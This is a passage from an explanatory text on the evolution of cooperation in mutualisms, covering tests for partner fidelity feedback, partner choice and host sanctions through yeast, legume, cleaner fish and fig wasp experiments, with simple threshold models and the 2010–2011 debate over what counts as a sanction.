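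If partner fidelity feedback explains this result, stirring the colonies should reverse it. The first test was inconclusive. When Momeni and colleagues mixed six colonies with a glass rod every day, cooperators won in some and cheaters in others. Cells of both types were acquiring mutations that helped them grow on scarce lysine. Mixing spread the best mutants through the whole colony, so whichever type had the best mutation won.

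The researchers then took two cultures that had already adapted to scarce lysine and in which cheaters had an advantage of about 8%. They grew them on an undisturbed gel, on a gel that they mixed daily from the fifth day, and in well-mixed liquid. Cooperators gained on the undisturbed gel, and cheaters gained in the other two. Because the researchers picked cultures with successful cheaters, the experiment can't show how often cheaters win in mixed cultures generally. But the same cultures grew under all three conditions, so the results are good evidence that lasting neighbourhoods protected the cooperators. Computer simulations without new mutations gave the same pattern, whether cheaters had a 2% or an 8% advantage.

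Feedback protected the cooperators only under certain conditions. When the researchers started a colony with enough cells to cover the gel two layers deep, cooperators gained at the spreading edge but not in the crowded centre, where every cell already touched cells of all types. When simulated cells released 200 times as much of the nutrients, the surplus drifted away from the cells that had earned it, and cheaters outcompeted the cooperators. In the inequality, this corresponds to more lineages sharing each return. A cheater with a mutation that let it take up lysine at very low concentrations beat the cooperators even on an undisturbed gel.

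In another set of simulations, Momeni and colleagues replaced the cheater with strains that released some adenine, but less than the cooperator did. The less a strain released, the more isolated it became and the worse it did. Partner choice could produce the same pattern, but the simulated cells had no way to favor partners that released more, so outcomes like these are not enough to infer choice.

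### Breaking up the association

The yeast experiments suggest a general way to test for feedback by breaking up the association, leaving everything else as it was, and seeing whether cheaters gain. The experimenter first has to measure how cheaters do when neither partner depends on the other, as on the gel with added nutrients. Otherwise it is unclear whether a cheater fails to spread because it cheats or because it grows slowly.

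The test gets harder if the partners may also discriminate. Shou's solution amounts to comparing four situations.

| | Discrimination working | Discrimination disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Association intact | feedback and discrimination | feedback only |
| Association broken up | discrimination only | neither |

If cooperators do better in the top left cell than in the bottom left one, feedback adds to the effect of discrimination. But breaking up the association can also disable discrimination. For example, a microbe might choose among its neighbours by sensing which side a nutrient comes from, and stirring would remove that cue. In that case, the researcher has to compare the two cells on the right, using a mutant that cannot discriminate.

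Partner choice and partner fidelity feedback can work together in some bacteria that carry genes for a toxin and its antidote. Under stress, a few of these bacteria burst and release the toxin, which kills competitors that lack the antidote. Shou counts this as choice because the toxin doesn't harm the carriers. As an illustration, Shou supposes that 10% of carriers burst and that each kills two non-carriers. In a well-mixed population of 210 carriers and 40 non-carriers, 21 carriers die, enough to kill all the non-carriers. With 50 carriers and 200 non-carriers, 5 carriers die and kill only 10 non-carriers. The carriers lose 10% of their number and the non-carriers lose 5%, so choice alone works only when carriers are already common. When Lin Chao and Bruce Levin ran the experiment in 1981, carriers increased on a structured surface even from very low numbers. Feedback accounts for the difference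 between the surface and the mixed culture.

An experimenter can't stir the bacteria in a bean plant's roots, but can move symbionts to randomly chosen hosts each generation or put more strains into each host. Adding strains gives a more precise prediction. With the numbers used above, cheaters should lose in hosts with up to three equal lineages and gain in hosts with four. Shou recommends measuring the costs and benefits separately, calculating from the unadjusted values how cooperators should fare, and looking for a further mechanism only if that calculation fails to predict the outcome.

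In legumes, putting two strains into the same nodule weakens partner fidelity feedback, but it also weakens any sanction that falls on the whole nodule. If cheaters gained in mixed nodules, the result would therefore be consistent with either mechanism. To separate the two, the experiment would have to include plants that cannot cut off nodules.

Passing the test does not prove that the partners are unresponsive either. In proportional tit-for-tat, a strategy Shou discusses for games with several players, a player cooperates with a probability equal to the fraction of the others who cooperated in the last round. The player reacts to cheating, but the reaction affects the whole group, including cooperators. The strategy survives only if groups last and differ greatly in how many of their members use it, so Shou classes it as feedback. A mechanism can therefore involve memory and response and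 still be feedback, provided that the response does not target particular individuals.

### A mutualism with nothing but feedback

The clearest theoretical case for feedback is the model in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* (Sally Grasso and colleagues, 2025). The plant is good at gathering carbon and the fungus at gathering phosphorus. In each of ten rounds, both gather, exchange a fixed percentage of what they gathered, and grow by the amount of whichever element they have less of. Their final sizes are their fitness. Either can take from the other instead of giving, but neither can choose a partner, punish or leave.

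A calculation with the model's equations shows why cheating can fail here. Suppose the plant gathers only a tenth as much phosphorus as carbon and the fungus gathers no carbon. Both start at size 1. The plant gives away half the carbon it gathers, and the fungus gives away half the phosphorus it gathers. The plant then has 0.5 units of carbon and 0.6 of phosphorus, so it grows by 0.5. The fungus has 0.5 of each and also grows by 0.5.

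If the fungus gives only 30% of its phosphorus, it keeps 0.7 units but still grows by 0.5, because carbon limits it. The plant has only 0.4 units of phosphorus and grows by 0.4. In the next round the smaller plant gives 0.7 units of carbon instead of 0.75, and the fungus reaches 2.2 instead of 2.25. Withholding phosphorus it couldn't use gained the fungus nothing in the first round and reduced its growth in the second, because its partner was smaller.

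Most models of mutualism assume that giving always harms the giver to some degree. In Grasso and colleagues' model, giving away a surplus does no harm until it limits the giver's own growth. Beyond that point *c* is positive again, and the number of lineages that share the return would matter as before.

The researchers simulated evolution for 231 combinations of the plant's ability to gather its own phosphorus and the fungus's ability to gather its own carbon. Stable mutualism evolved in 66% of the combinations. In another 8%, the outcome drifted between mutualism and parasitism, and in 25% no stable exchange existed. Stability depended on how much the partners needed each other. Stable mutualism was always possible when each partner was at most 75% as good at gathering its weaker element as its stronger one, and never possible when either reached 95%. The outcome percentages are shares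 of the model settings tested, so they don't estimate how many real mutualisms depend on feedback alone.

Grasso and colleagues acknowledge that real plants and fungi usually have several partners, which could destabilise the mutualism. They also didn't test how many rounds are necessary, so the model can't show how long an association has to last.

Even with one plant and one fungus, feedback did not always lead to cooperation. Under most settings that allowed stable mutualism, some starting strategies led to extinction. If the plant and the fungus both began by taking, each could gain by taking still more, because a weakened partner could take less from it. The damage escalated until one or both died out. Grasso and colleagues suggest that the ability to abandon a harmful partner might have prevented these extinctions.

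## Testing for partner choice

The simulated plants and fungi could not refuse or abandon a harmful partner. An organism that can do so needs an assessment, meaning information that differs between good and bad partners, and a decision rule that turns this information into different responses. Neither requires a brain. For example, a plant has both if it detects how much nitrogen a nodule delivers and adjusts the nodule's oxygen supply accordingly.

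Female fruit flies (*Drosophila melanogaster*) have plenty of mates to choose from but cannot assess which will harm them least. Males add a toxic protein to their semen, which shortens the female's life but increases the number of her offspring that they father. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, point out that competition between males could in principle make them less toxic, but only if females could test the semen before mating.

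### How a chooser can assess its partners

In the 2004 paper that redefined partner choice, Sachs and colleagues describe three systems of assessment. In one, the chooser offers its resource in small parcels. Some fish that are male and female at the same time spawn this way, releasing a few eggs for the partner to fertilise and then waiting for the partner to release some. A fish that released all its eggs at once would have nothing left to withhold. The chooser still gives the first parcel before it knows anything about its partner, so parcels limit the loss to a cheater but don't prevent it. They count as choice in the narrow sense only if each parcel is a separate exchange.

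A chooser can also divide its resource among several places, as a legume does among its nodules, and compare the return from each. Hammerstein and Noë describe trading with many partners at once and dropping the least profitable ones as a straightforward way to choose. This method suits a large host with many small symbionts. But the host has already fed every partner by the time it can compare them, so dropping one is a sanction in the terminology used here.

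Finally, a chooser can watch how a potential partner treats others. Only this method shows the partner's behaviour before the chooser risks anything, but it works only if the partner treats different individuals in much the same way. A chooser can also see a signal, such as a bright colour, before the exchange, but a bad partner may be able to fake it. Screening needs no assessment, because the host responds to every partner in the same way. For example, a young bobtail squid's antibacterial defences seem to keep out most bacteria except the light-producing ones it needs.

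### Absolute and relative rules

A chooser may follow an absolute rule, accepting any partner that meets a fixed standard, or a relative rule, comparing the partners on offer and favouring the better ones. Suppose a host meets two symbionts, one returning 2 units of a nutrient and the other 3. Under an absolute standard of 4 units it would refuse both, but under a relative rule it would accept the one that returns 3.

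A symbiont that already meets a fixed standard gains nothing by giving more, whereas under a relative rule it gains by giving more than its rivals. But if all symbionts give equally little, the relative rule penalizes none of them.

Hammerstein and Noë discuss a relative rule called linear proportional discrimination, from a model of plants trading with mycorrhizal fungi. Each trader divides what it gives among its partners in proportion to what it receives from each. A plant that gets 3 units of phosphorus from one fungus and 1 from another would send the first three quarters of the carbon it trades and the second one quarter. In the model, trade lasted only if each individual had enough competitors of its own kind. Experiments show that plants and fungi that supply more also receive more, but as of 2016 nobody knew whether they followed the proportional rule.

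### Biological markets

Noë and Hammerstein introduced the idea of biological markets in two papers in the mid-1990s. In these markets, two classes of traders exchange goods or services, and members of at least one class can choose their partners. Members of the other class compete to be chosen, which raises what they offer. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma leaves out this competition because its payoffs are fixed and its players can't change partners.

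In an experiment with wild vervet monkeys, the benefits of providing food depended on how many monkeys could provide it. The researchers enabled one low-ranking female to provide food for her group, and the others groomed her in return. When a second female could also provide food, the benefits of being a provider fell significantly.

Partner choice weakens when the chooser has few alternatives, because refusing a poor partner means losing whatever that partner would have given. For example, a client fish might gain 5 from having its parasites removed and lose 2 to the cleaner's bites. If there is only one cleaner on its part of the reef, the client does better to accept the net gain of 3 than to leave with nothing. If a second cleaner nearby offers a net gain of 4, the client should switch. The first cleaner therefore has a reason to bite less only if the second one exists.

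Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021), in *Nothing better to do?*, simulated a more demanding situation, in which individuals need both a partner and a resource to work on together. They placed 100 individuals among patches of food that were most rewarding when two shared each patch. An individual could see how many others were on a patch and how much they contributed, and it could move without penalty. Contributions rose above what suited the individual's immediate interest only when there were at least 50 patches. With fewer, the patches were crowded, so attracting another partner was harmful. When the best group size was three or more, such cooperation didn't evolve at all.

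Ecoffet and colleagues use this result to explain why animals that hunt in groups show little sign of choosing cooperative companions. The problem is less serious for most mutualisms, because the partner is the resource and a chooser only needs enough partners within reach.

### When choice makes cooperation pay

Alternatives also matter to the partner that might be refused. The condition below is this reference's own illustration, not a published result. Suppose a partner gains *V* from being accepted and loses *c* by helping, which it does only if accepted. The chooser refuses cheaters with probability *d* and wrongly refuses cooperators with probability *e*. A refused partner gets *u*, the value of its outside option.

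A cooperator can expect (1 − *e*)(*V* − *c*) + *eu*, and a cheater can expect (1 − *d*)*V* + *du*. If acceptance is worth more than the outside option, cooperation pays when

*d* > *e* + *c*(1 − *e*)/(*V* − *u*).

The table gives the threshold when *V* is 5, *c* is 1 and *e* is 0.1.

| Outside option (*u*) | Chance of refusing a cheater must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 |
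| 3 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1 (impossible) |

A chooser that catches three cheaters in ten is good enough to favor cooperation if a refused partner gets nothing. If the refused partner's outside option, *u*, is 3, the chooser has to catch more than half. At 4, a refused partner does as well as an accepted cooperator, so even perfect discrimination can't give cooperators an advantage. A refused partner can often try elsewhere, so *u* tends to be high where many other choosers accept anyone.

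The threshold also rises if the chooser wrongly refuses 30% of cooperators instead of 10%, from 0.28 to 0.44 when *u* is 0 and from 0.55 to 0.65 when *u* is 3. If the chooser refuses cooperators and cheaters equally often, partners have no reason to cooperate, however high the refusal rate is.

If a partner has to spend effort on helping before it knows whether the chooser will accept it, as a yucca moth does when she gathers pollen, the threshold becomes *e* + *c*/(*V* − *u*), which is 0.30 when *u* is 0 and 0.60 when *u* is 3. Cooperation is then a little harder to sustain, because a cooperator refused by mistake still bears the cost of helping.

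### The equal-terms test

The yeast experiments showed that cooperators can end up with more partners than cheaters do even when no cell can choose. To show choice, a researcher has to rule out the other ways a good partner might gain more, by offering one chooser two partners on equal terms and measuring how much benefit each receives.

Two partners are offered on equal terms when they are available at the same time, at the same distance, and with the same opportunity to receive the benefit (Shou makes this a formal requirement of spatial equivalence). They should differ only in the service they provide. If they are different strains or species, the chooser may be responding to another difference between them, so it is better to vary the service of otherwise similar partners. Swapping their positions between trials shows whether the chooser prefers one side.

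Researchers should measure what the chooser gives each partner early on, because feedback may produce differences in how many descendants each partner leaves or how large it has grown after several weeks. Partner choice in the narrow sense also requires the chooser to favour one partner before exchanging anything with either.

An equal split means the chooser does not discriminate between those two partners. It may still discriminate between others, since two partners that both meet an absolute standard get the same treatment. Offering each partner alone as well as in pairs helps to show whether the standard is absolute or relative. A chooser with an absolute standard treats a middling partner the same whatever the alternative, whereas one with a relative standard favours it over a poor partner and neglects it beside a good one.

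### Cleaner fish and their clients

The cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, is the best-studied case of partner choice between species. It prefers eating a client's mucus to eating its parasites, so it is tempted to cheat. Most clients don't eat other fish and have no way to cheat the cleaner in return, which rules out anything like tit-for-tat. Resident clients live in small home ranges with a single cleaning station, while choosy clients range widely enough to visit several.

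In the field, Bshary and Schäffer (2002) found that choosy clients often returned to a cleaner that had inspected them, but switched to another after being ignored. Cleaners also tend to serve choosy clients before residents. But Bshary and Grutter, in *Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force*, noted that choosy clients are often larger and might carry more parasites, so cleaners might prefer them simply because they offer more food.

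Their experiment, published in 2002, removed that difference. They gave 12 cleaners two plastic plates with equal amounts of prawn. If a cleaner fed from the "resident" plate first, the experimenters pulled the "choosy" plate away, but they left the resident plate in place until the cleaner had eaten from it. A cleaner could eat from both only by starting with the choosy plate. In the first session of five trials the cleaners showed no clear preference, but in the second, 10 of the 12 usually started with the choosy plate. The next day the experimenters swapped the plates' roles. The preference disappeared at first, and then 11 of the 12 learned the new order.

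In a second version, the experimenters removed whichever plate the cleaner ignored but brought the resident plate back soon after. Again, 11 of the 12 cleaners came to prefer the choosy plate. Because the amounts of food were equal, this is good evidence that a client's readiness to leave can win it faster service. The cleaners could have been following a very simple rule, such as avoiding the plate they had emptied last. Apart from leaving, the cleaner got the same treatment at both plates, so the experiment tested how cleaners respond to clients that can go elsewhere, not whether anyone prefers a more cooperative partner.

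Four years later, Bshary and Grutter tested partner choice by clients in *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism*. They put a client fish in the middle of a three-part tank, where it could watch a cleaner on either side through one-way mirrors. Each cleaner had a model fish beside it. One model had mashed prawn on it, so the cleaner fed from it and seemed to be serving a client. The other had none, and its cleaner mostly ignored it. Cleaners interacted with the model for 250 seconds on average when it had prawn on it and 20 seconds when it didn't.

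In both years of the experiment, the 14 clients tested that year spent significantly more than half their time near the cleaner that seemed to be cooperating. Bshary and Grutter changed which side that cleaner was on between trials, and dropped the same amount of prawn into the other compartment in case food attracted the clients. This comes close to an equal-terms test of narrow choice, since the client had exchanged nothing with either cleaner. However, the alternative was a cleaner of unknown quality, not one that the client had seen cheat, and the researchers measured how long clients spent near each cleaner, not how much cleaning took place. Clients might also have been drawn to the cleaner because it was busy.

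The same paper tested whether being watched could make cleaners cooperate. The researchers offered the fish plates of fish flakes and prawn, which cleaners prefer to flakes. Eating a flake stood for eating a parasite, and eating prawn stood for biting the client. For 12 cleaners, the researchers removed only the plate from which the cleaner ate prawn. For another 12, they removed both plates if the cleaner ate prawn from the first, as if a watching client had left. A cleaner in the second group could get the most food, five items, by eating both flakes on the first plate, leaving its prawn, and then eating two flakes and a prawn from the second. If it ate the prawn on the first plate, it got three items at most.

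The cleaners in the second group ate only flakes from the first plate in a median of 7 of the 20 rounds, compared with 1.5 in the first group. They learned the restraint only partly, but the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. Together with the mirror experiment, this result supports the argument that clients use what they see and that cleaners can learn to behave better when a client's decision depends on it.

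Adam (2010), in *Competition encourages cooperation*, looked for the same effect in the wild within a single species. He watched ornate butterflyfish, which live in pairs and defend territories, in a lagoon on the Pacific island of Moorea. Of 32 territories, 8 had no cleaner wrasse station, 11 had one, and 13 had two or more. Fish with several stations tended to be slightly larger, so Adam compared fish of similar size.

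Butterflyfish that could switch cleaners got priority, but cleaners did not cheat them any less often, and the fish often chased cleaners that bit them. Choice thus seems to have shortened the wait without reducing the biting, which punishment or some other check may limit. Different parts of the same partner's cooperation can therefore need different labels. Adam's study is observational, and territories with more stations may differ in ways he did not measure, but it gives reason not to infer from faster service that choice also prevents cheating.

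### How choice can remove its own advantage

A host must benefit from choosing, as well as be able to choose. Suppose a good partner is worth 5 to a host and a cheater is worth nothing. If 20% of the available partners cheat, a host that always finds a good one gains 1 more on average than a host that takes whichever partner arrives first. If 1% cheat, it gains only 0.05 more, which may be less than what it loses by choosing. Successful choice makes cheaters rarer, which reduces the benefit of choosing.

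Foster and Kokko (2006) simulated this process in *Cheating can stabilize cooperation in mutualisms*. Their hosts varied in how much they helped their symbionts and how strongly they favoured cooperative ones. The symbionts varied in how much they helped, and many unrelated strains shared each host, so helping could spread among them only if hosts were choosy. Choice and cooperation both increased at first. Once nearly all the symbionts were cooperating, being choosy reduced a host's fitness without any benefit, and less choosy hosts replaced the choosy ones. Cheaters then spread, and the hosts eventually stopped helping as well.

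A small loss of host fitness was enough to produce this collapse. In the simulation described in detail, choice never lowered the hosts' average fitness by more than 5%, and the loss was below 2% when the symbionts' cooperation disappeared. Nobody had measured this loss in real hosts, so the result shows that even a small loss could matter but doesn't imply that real choice is about to vanish.

A steady supply of poor partners prevented the collapse. Foster and Kokko added immigrants each generation from an outside population whose symbionts still varied in how much they helped. Cooperation collapsed when immigrants made up one symbiont in 100,000, rose and fell in cycles at one in 10,000, and was stable at one in 100. Cooperation also lasted when mutation made 10% of the symbionts at each level of helping drop one level every generation.

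A similar problem in mate choice is called the lek paradox. If females always choose the males with the best genes, the males should become so alike that choosing is pointless. Foster and Kokko suspect that the problem is milder in mutualisms. A choosy host gains direct benefits such as nutrients, so choosing is worthwhile even among genetically identical partners if their surroundings make them differ.

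If a researcher runs the equal-terms test with partners from a population in which almost all of them cooperate, the result may be an equal split because there is nothing to choose between. The test should therefore include a partner known to be poor. If the chooser still doesn't discriminate, its ancestors may have lost the ability after cheaters became rare. A different population of the same species that still meets cheaters regularly could give the opposite result.

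## Testing for sanctions and separating them from feedback

A test for sanctions, like a test for partner choice, needs a partner known to cooperate poorly. The most informative experiments start by creating such a partner.

A sanction has four steps. First, the host feeds or houses a partner before it can assess the partner's service. Second, the service turns out to be poor. Third, the host gives that partner, or the module it lives in, less than it gives the others. Fourth, the partner leaves fewer descendants as a result than it would have left by serving well. *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms* calls mutualisms of this kind, including those of figs and yuccas, "pay-first, evaluate-later".

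Waiting lets a legume penalise cheaters that it couldn't recognise at the root. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* describes two ways these cheaters arise. Bacteria that fix no nitrogen can acquire the genes for the entry signals from other bacteria. A mutation can also stop a good strain from fixing nitrogen without changing its signals. Such mutants appear often because bacteria divide within hours, while their host takes months or years to reproduce.

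Researchers tend to take the last of the four steps for granted, but it doesn't always happen. *Heterhelus* beetles pollinate the Japanese red elder, and their larvae grow up in its fruit. The plant drops most of the fruit that contains larvae, which would normally be a penalty because insects in such fruit usually die when it falls. *Falling Fruit Reveals a Hidden Pact Between Plants and Pollinating Beetles* (The Debrief) reports that many of the beetle larvae survive, leaving the fallen fruit to burrow into the soil and finish growing there. Kobe University (2026), where the beetle researchers work, presents the dropped fruit as a compromise that both sides can tolerate. If the larvae do as well on the ground as on the plant, the elder has saved resources without sanctioning the beetles.

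### When a penalty makes cooperation pay

The condition below is this reference's own illustration. Suppose a symbiont gains *V* from the exchange, and serving the host costs it *c*. The host penalises a cheater with probability *p* and a cooperator, by mistake, with probability *f*. A penalty removes a fraction *z* of *V*. A cooperator can expect *V* − *c* − *fzV*, and a cheater can expect *V* − *pzV*. Cooperation pays if

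*V* · *z* · (*p* − *f*) > *c*.

If *V* is 5 and *c* is 1, as in the illustration for partner choice, and the host penalises 80% of cheaters and 10% of cooperators, *z* must exceed 0.29. Taking away a third of what a penalised cheater would have gained is therefore enough. The table shows how the threshold changes when the host is less accurate.

| Chance of penalising a cheater (*p*) | Chance of penalising a cooperator (*f*) | Fraction of *V* the penalty must remove (*z*) |
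|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 (break-even only) |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | impossible |

A host that fails to penalise many cheaters and a host that penalises many cooperators can have the same threshold, because only the difference between the probability of penalising a cheater (*p*) and the probability of penalising a cooperator (*f*) counts. Harsher penalties can make up for poor accuracy only to a point. If *p* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.1, even a host that destroys everything it penalises can't make cooperating more beneficial than cheating.

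A partner's options elsewhere also matter, through their effect on *z*. A bacterium inside a nodule cannot leave, so it bears the whole penalty. A cleaner fish that loses one client can inspect the next, and what it eats there reduces its loss.

Few cheaters withhold everything. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, point out that sanctions must be sensitive to even small differences if slightly less beneficial partners can gain by diverting resources to their own reproduction. If a strain that cuts its service by a tenth saves 0.1 instead of the 1 it would save by withholding everything, a tenth of the original penalty would deter it, but the host has to detect a 10% shortfall. Peas can detect fairly small differences. *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* reports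 that they sanctioned a less effective strain even when the gap between strains was smaller than any earlier experiments had tested.

### Soybeans without nitrogen

In the argon experiment with soybeans, Kiers and colleagues stopped rhizobia from fixing nitrogen in whole plants, half of a root system, or single nodules. This forced cheating lowered the rhizobia's reproductive success by about 50%.

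Only the tests at smaller scales help separate sanctions from feedback. A soybean that gets no nitrogen from any of its nodules becomes a weak plant, and its bacteria might do badly just because it has little carbon to supply. When only half of the root system fixes no nitrogen, both halves still draw on the same leaves, so the plant's general condition can't explain why one half does worse. Monitoring of the nodules also suggested that the plant had reduced the oxygen supply to those that fixed no nitrogen. If so, a carbon shortage can't fully explain how the plant treated those nodules.

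In this experiment, *z* · (*p* − *f*) was about 0.5, so a real cheater would gain only if serving the plant would have used up more than half of what it got from the association. The figure is approximate because bacteria that have no nitrogen to fix may not save the energy that a real cheater saves.

### Wasps without pollen

The best evidence that sanctions differ between hosts comes from fig wasps. In *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism* (2010), Jandér and Herre compared six fig species near the Panama Canal, each with its own wasps. In four, the female wasps pollinate actively, collecting pollen in special pockets and later placing it on the flowers. The other two species produce so much pollen that it covers the wasps as they leave, with no effort on their part.

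To make pollen-free cheaters, Jandér and Herre opened nearly ripe figs while the female wasps were still inside the flowers where they had grown, and removed the male flowers that hold the pollen. They then put a single wasp, with or without pollen, into each fig on branches they had covered with mesh bags. They used the share of figs that ripened and the number of offspring in each to calculate the fitness of pollen-free wasps relative to wasps with pollen.

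| | *Ficus citrifolia* (active) | *Ficus popenoei* (active) | Two passive species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpollinated figs that ripened, relative to pollinated figs | 2.8% | 78% | no difference |
| Wasp offspring in ripe unpollinated figs, relative to pollinated figs | 4.9% | 88% | no difference |
| Fitness of a lone pollen-free wasp, relative to a lone pollinator | 0.14% | 67% | no difference |
| Wild wasps that had a fig to themselves | 52% | 6.9% | – |
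| Wild wasps that carried no pollen | 0.5% (average of the three other active species) | 5% | none of 2,151 |

The table shows the two extremes among the active species. A lone wasp that brought no pollen left about one seven-hundredth as many offspring as a pollinator in *F. citrifolia*, and two thirds as many in *F. popenoei*. The passive species did not penalise pollen-free wasps, and in the wild they seemed not to need to, since wasps leaving their figs can hardly avoid carrying pollen.

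Across the four active species, pollen-free wasps were rarer where sanctions were stronger. The correlation was −0.996 and hardly changed after the researchers allowed for shared ancestry, but it is based on only four data points. The explanation also assumes that pollen-free wasps inherit the trait and gain something from it, and neither was yet known.

In *F. popenoei*, a wasp is alone in her fig only 6.9% of the time. If she escapes the penalty for cheating whenever another wasp brings pollen, cheating reduces her offspring by about 2% on average (0.069 × 0.33), compared with roughly 52% in *F. citrifolia*. Active pollinators spend 2–5% of their time inside a fig placing pollen on flowers. If a wasp could use that time to lay eggs at the usual rate, cheating would leave her with about as many offspring as pollinating in *F. popenoei*, but far fewer in *F. citrifolia*. This calculation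 is rough, but it is consistent with the higher number of pollen-free wasps in *F. popenoei*.

This depends on whether a cheater escapes sanctions by sharing a fig with a pollinator, which Jandér and colleagues tested two years later in *F. nymphaeifolia*, a close relative. They put two wasps into each fig, and in 28 figs only one carried pollen. They used DNA to match the offspring to their mothers. The pollen-free mothers produced about half of the offspring or more, and their offspring were not significantly smaller. Pollen-free wasps also did better beside a pollinator than beside another pollen-free wasp.

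This experiment also addresses the possibility that larvae in unpollinated figs might starve simply because unfertilised flowers are worse food. The loss would then follow directly from the cheater's failure to pollinate, without any response from the tree. But a pollinating wasp fertilises the flowers in which she lays her eggs, so her larvae should then have done better than those of a pollen-free wasp in the same fig. They didn't, at least in this species, so the tree seems to supply whole figs according to how well they are pollinated. Jandér and colleagues used only two trees, one with very few figs, and the trees differed in whether a second pollinator brought the fig any further gain.

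A fig tree's penalty can also be selective, rather than just reducing the size of the brood. *Discriminative host sanctions in a fig-wasp mutualism* (2014) reports that in unpollinated figs, offspring losses start soon after egg-laying and fall mainly on daughters. Only daughters leave to lay eggs in other figs, so losing them reduces a cheating wasp's reproductive success more than losing the same number of sons.

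### Cheaters that share a module

Figs and yuccas both respond to whole modules, so *p* − *f* shrinks when insects share one. In a fig, one wasp's pollen protects a cheater in the same fig, so *p* falls. In a yucca flower, damage by one moth can lead the plant to drop the flower, which also kills the eggs of a less damaging moth in that flower, so *f* rises.

If a fraction *m* of a legume's symbionts live in mixed nodules, where cheaters and cooperators always fare equally, the difference between *p* and *f* is multiplied by 1 − *m*. With the numbers used above, the penalty must remove 57% of *V* when *m* is one half, and no penalty works once *m* exceeds 0.71. Jandér and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which between 7% and 74% of nodules held several strains, so the penalty needed, and whether any penalty works, could differ a great deal among legumes.

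Sanctioning whole nodules more harshly doesn't solve the problem of mixed nodules. According to *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis*, a plant that spares these nodules lets cheaters thrive, while one that tightens its sanctions also harms the bacteria that fix as much nitrogen as they can. To sanction only the cheaters, the plant would have to treat strains differently inside the same nodule.

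There is some evidence that legumes can discriminate between more and less beneficial strains of rhizobia. In *Hosts winnow symbionts with multiple layers of absolute and conditional discrimination mechanisms*, more beneficial strains left more living cells than less beneficial ones, both in separate nodules and in shared ones. But these were different strains, and the better nitrogen fixers might have left more living cells because they were also better competitors.

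The host's accuracy can also change from week to week. For *Managing Friends and Foes*, researchers grew peas with one strain that fixed nitrogen and one that didn't. After four weeks they exposed some of the plants to aphids for three days, and two weeks later they measured how much space each strain occupied in the nodules. In plants without aphids, the non-fixing strain occupied less space in mixed nodules than the fixing strain. In plants exposed to aphids, they detected no difference between the strains. A plant's defence against insects may interfere with its control over bacteria, so a sanction measured in a pest-free greenhouse may be stronger than one in the field.

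Peas also penalised a less effective strain less severely when it held more of their nodules, according to *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*. The plant seems to regulate nodules across its whole root system, since neighbouring nodules had no special effect on each other. It may compare nodules directly, or it may hold each one to a threshold that depends on the plant's overall carbon and nitrogen. Under either rule, a rare cheater is penalised more than a common one. In the illustrative condition, with *f* at 0.1, no penalty can deter cheating once *p* drops to 0.3, so a poor strain that became common could stay common on plants that would have kept it rare if it had started rare.

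Cleaner fish get around the problem of the shared module in another way. They often inspect clients in pairs, and a client that leaves after a bite deprives both cleaners of food. Jandér and colleagues report that the male often punishes the female if she bites, and that pairs cheat less often than single cleaners. Unlike the client's departure, the male's punishment affects only the cleaner that bit.

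### Costly punishment and the 2011 exchange

Clients sometimes chase a cleaner that bit them, and Jandér and Herre cite evidence that the cleaner then treats them better. Chasing takes effort that the client recovers only through the cleaner's later behaviour, so it is a fairly clear case of costly punishment. A fig tree can't recover anything this way, because the wasp is dead by the time the tree responds.

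Weyl and colleagues (2010) counted punishment as a sanction only if it also hurt the punisher. They borrowed their framework from the economics of employment, where an employer can't observe a worker's effort directly and has to tie the reward to something it can observe. On their definition, a host that sanctions infers what its symbiont has done and punishes cheating. This requires what game theorists call commitment, because when carrying out a threat would hurt the host, the threat deters cheating only if the host is bound to do it. Feedback needs no commitment, because the host only does what benefits it.

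In a model of coevolution, costly punishment was unlikely to evolve in a host that did not already have it. Harvard Gazette's *I'll get mine, Jack* (2010) explains the researchers' alternative, feedback, in which the plant reacts to a cheating symbiont as it would to infertile soil, and to a good one as it would to a patch of sunlight.

Kiers, Denison, Kawakita and Herre objected in a letter to the same journal. They pointed out that the model had one symbiont, while a host usually has many, and complained that it equated sanctions with costly punishment. They said that researchers working on sanctions had meant an efficient way of distributing resources among partners, which affected the partners' fitness as a by-product. They also thought that Weyl and colleagues had the biology of legumes wrong.

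In *Reply to Kiers et al*, Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2011) agreed with their critics that hosts have many symbionts, but argued that modules let the host respond to each one separately, so the model's results would hold except where symbionts mix within a module. They also agreed that the host was distributing resources efficiently, as they had argued themselves, but they called this partner fidelity feedback, while their critics called it host sanctions.

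Neither side was entirely right about what "sanctions" had meant before 2010. The model that West and colleagues published in 2002 involved no sacrifice by the plant, and some months before the economists' paper appeared, Jandér and Herre suspected that a fig tree drops unpollinated figs to direct its resources to more profitable ones. But Kiers, Rousseau and Denison (2006) wrote in the full title of *Measured sanctions* that legumes detect differences in cooperation "and punish accordingly", and *Punishment important in plant-pollinator relationship* (2010) quotes Herre as saying that the fig study was about "the all-too-human theme of crime and punishment". Economists had some reason to read such phrases literally, as describing punishment that requires a sacrifice by the plant. Jandér and Herre (2016) later defined sanctions as mechanisms that reduce the fitness of uncooperative symbionts.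 They did not specify whether the host must sacrifice anything.

Some disagreement about facts remained. Weyl and colleagues noted that the argon experiment assumes soybeans can't sense how much nitrogen gas surrounds their roots. If they could, the plants might have been reacting to the altered air rather than to the bacteria's failure to fix nitrogen. This is unlikely, but the experiment alone can't exclude it. Their more useful point was that showing a harmful response to cheaters isn't enough to establish either theory, because both feedback and punishment require the harm to outweigh what cheating saves.

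### What a flower is worth to the plant

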